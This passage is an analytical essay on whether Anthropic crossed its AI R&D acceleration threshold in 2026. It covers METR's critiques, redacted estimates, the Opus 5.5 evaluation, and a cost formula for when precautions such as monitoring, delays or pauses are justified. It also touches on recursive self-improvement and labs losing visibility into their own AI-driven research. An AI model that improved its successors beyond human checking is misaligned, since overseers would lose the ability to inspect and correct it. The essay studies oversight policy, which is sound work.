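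The current threshold fits METR's objection about acceleration much better, because Anthropic can now meet it by doubling the pace of progress, even if people still do part of the research. Meeting it by replacing researchers has become harder, because a model must now substitute for the whole research staff. A model that could replace every entry-level researcher, but not the rest, would probably count only if it also sped up the company's progress enough.

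METR had also recommended leading indicators, measures that change before new models appear, such as the efficiency of algorithms or spending on research. In its August report, Anthropic discussed leading indicators and said they pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, according to Zinner. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, only 1.5% below 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

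No existing method can distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of 2. In its November study, METR estimated that progress in benchmark scores had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. If there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 1.3 and 3, and it is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, the chance that the pace had at least doubled is about 40%.

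### How sure the evidence on Claude Opus 5.5 was

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, came between these two assessments. METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1, without a sudden jump. This finding was relevant to both of the claims in Anthropic's system card that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers and that AI had not brought a sustained doubling of the pace.

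The lack of a jump over Fable 5.1 supports the claim about substitution quite well but the claim about pace much less. If a model is far from replacing researchers, moderate gains would not be enough for it to replace them. The pace of progress, though, can double if moderate gains arrive more often, even if no single model stands out.

The margin on pace was also narrow. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Because that is only a lower limit, the evidence Anthropic gave for its finding that the pace had not doubled was compatible with a doubling. Ruling out a doubling would require an upper limit below 2.

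Anthropic changed its position within seven weeks. Zinner traces the change through the documents for the company's planned share offering. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had by then concluded, from the November study and Anthropic's policy, that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

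A day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the system card and the announcement can both be true, since the card is about a single model and the announcement is about the company's research as a whole. A reader who checks only the system cards could easily miss that the company had crossed the threshold.

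Anthropic's policy allows it to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which is useful because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

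### The cost of a false alarm

If evaluators call an ordinary model a leap, the cost depends on what the company then does. Anthropic's plans for this stage, as Zinner describes them, consist mostly of extra work:

- recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour, by people as well as by AI systems;
- ambitious security research;
- systematic tests of whether models act as intended;
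- better internal searches for ways around the safeguards on its products.

If the alarm is false, the company has spent money and staff time on measures that would probably have been useful later. A false alarm could cost much more under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, because at the Critical level OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely (Amodei, 2026). His company would lose a great deal from a pause, but his first two reasons are still valid. False alarms also make people less likely to act on the next warning.

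Amodei wants companies to slow down enough to navigate the present period safely. He proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement. A slowdown is a smaller sacrifice than a halt, so it takes less evidence to justify.

### The cost of missing a real advance

Missing a real leap is harder to undo than raising a false alarm. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict as much progress within months as the current rate would bring in many years. Safeguards and laws planned for the slower pace would then arrive too late. The CSET workshop called automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise for similar reasons.

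The harm can also compound. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Rodriguez describes how a stronger model does more of the work on its successor, so the successor arrives sooner and there is less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose visibility into parts of its own work.

Waiting for proof becomes riskier as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles and evaluators need six months of data to confirm it, the company makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in a year at the old pace. If the pace rises fivefold, the equivalent is two and a half years. Companies often use new models in their own research before release, so an evaluation that ends just before release may come too late for much of the period that matters.

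### Setting the burden of proof

The two costs determine how much evidence a company needs before it acts. Let p be the probability that the new model is a real leap, F the cost of a precaution if it is not, and M the net harm that the precaution would prevent if it is. Inaction has an expected cost of pM, and the precaution has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

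> p > F / (F + M)

The table uses invented costs and assumes that each precaution would prevent net harm of 100 units.

| Precaution | Cost if the model is ordinary | Take it if the probability of a leap is above |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | 1 | 1% |
| A month's delay | 10 | 9% |
| A long pause | 100 | 50% |

Nobody knows how much harm a false alarm or a missed leap would do, and some precautions would prevent more harm than others. But the formula shows why the survey's lowest option, "less than 50%", was so unhelpful. That answer is enough to reject a precaution only if a false alarm would do at least as much harm as a missed leap. METR's suggested option of "less than 1%" would be enough even if a false alarm would do only about a hundredth as much harm.

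The same evidence can therefore be too weak for a pause but more than strong enough for closer monitoring. For example, a chance of about 40% that the pace has doubled would clearly justify the monitoring and the month's delay in the table, but not the long pause. Whether the pace has increased by a factor of 1.97 or 2.03 makes no practical difference to these choices, although it determines whether a company has formally crossed a threshold of exactly 2.

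A developer who wants to skip an easy precaution should have to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, or on the company's pace, that is clearly below the threshold. Showing that the model is similar to the last one is enough only if the last one had such a limit and the tests can still distinguish the two. People who call for a long halt should also have to show that a leap is likely or that the harm would far outweigh the losses from stopping. Some people think the harm could be as great as human extinction, in which case even a small probability could justify a halt. Much of the disagreement about pauses is therefore about how the possible harm compares with the losses from stopping, rather than about the test results.
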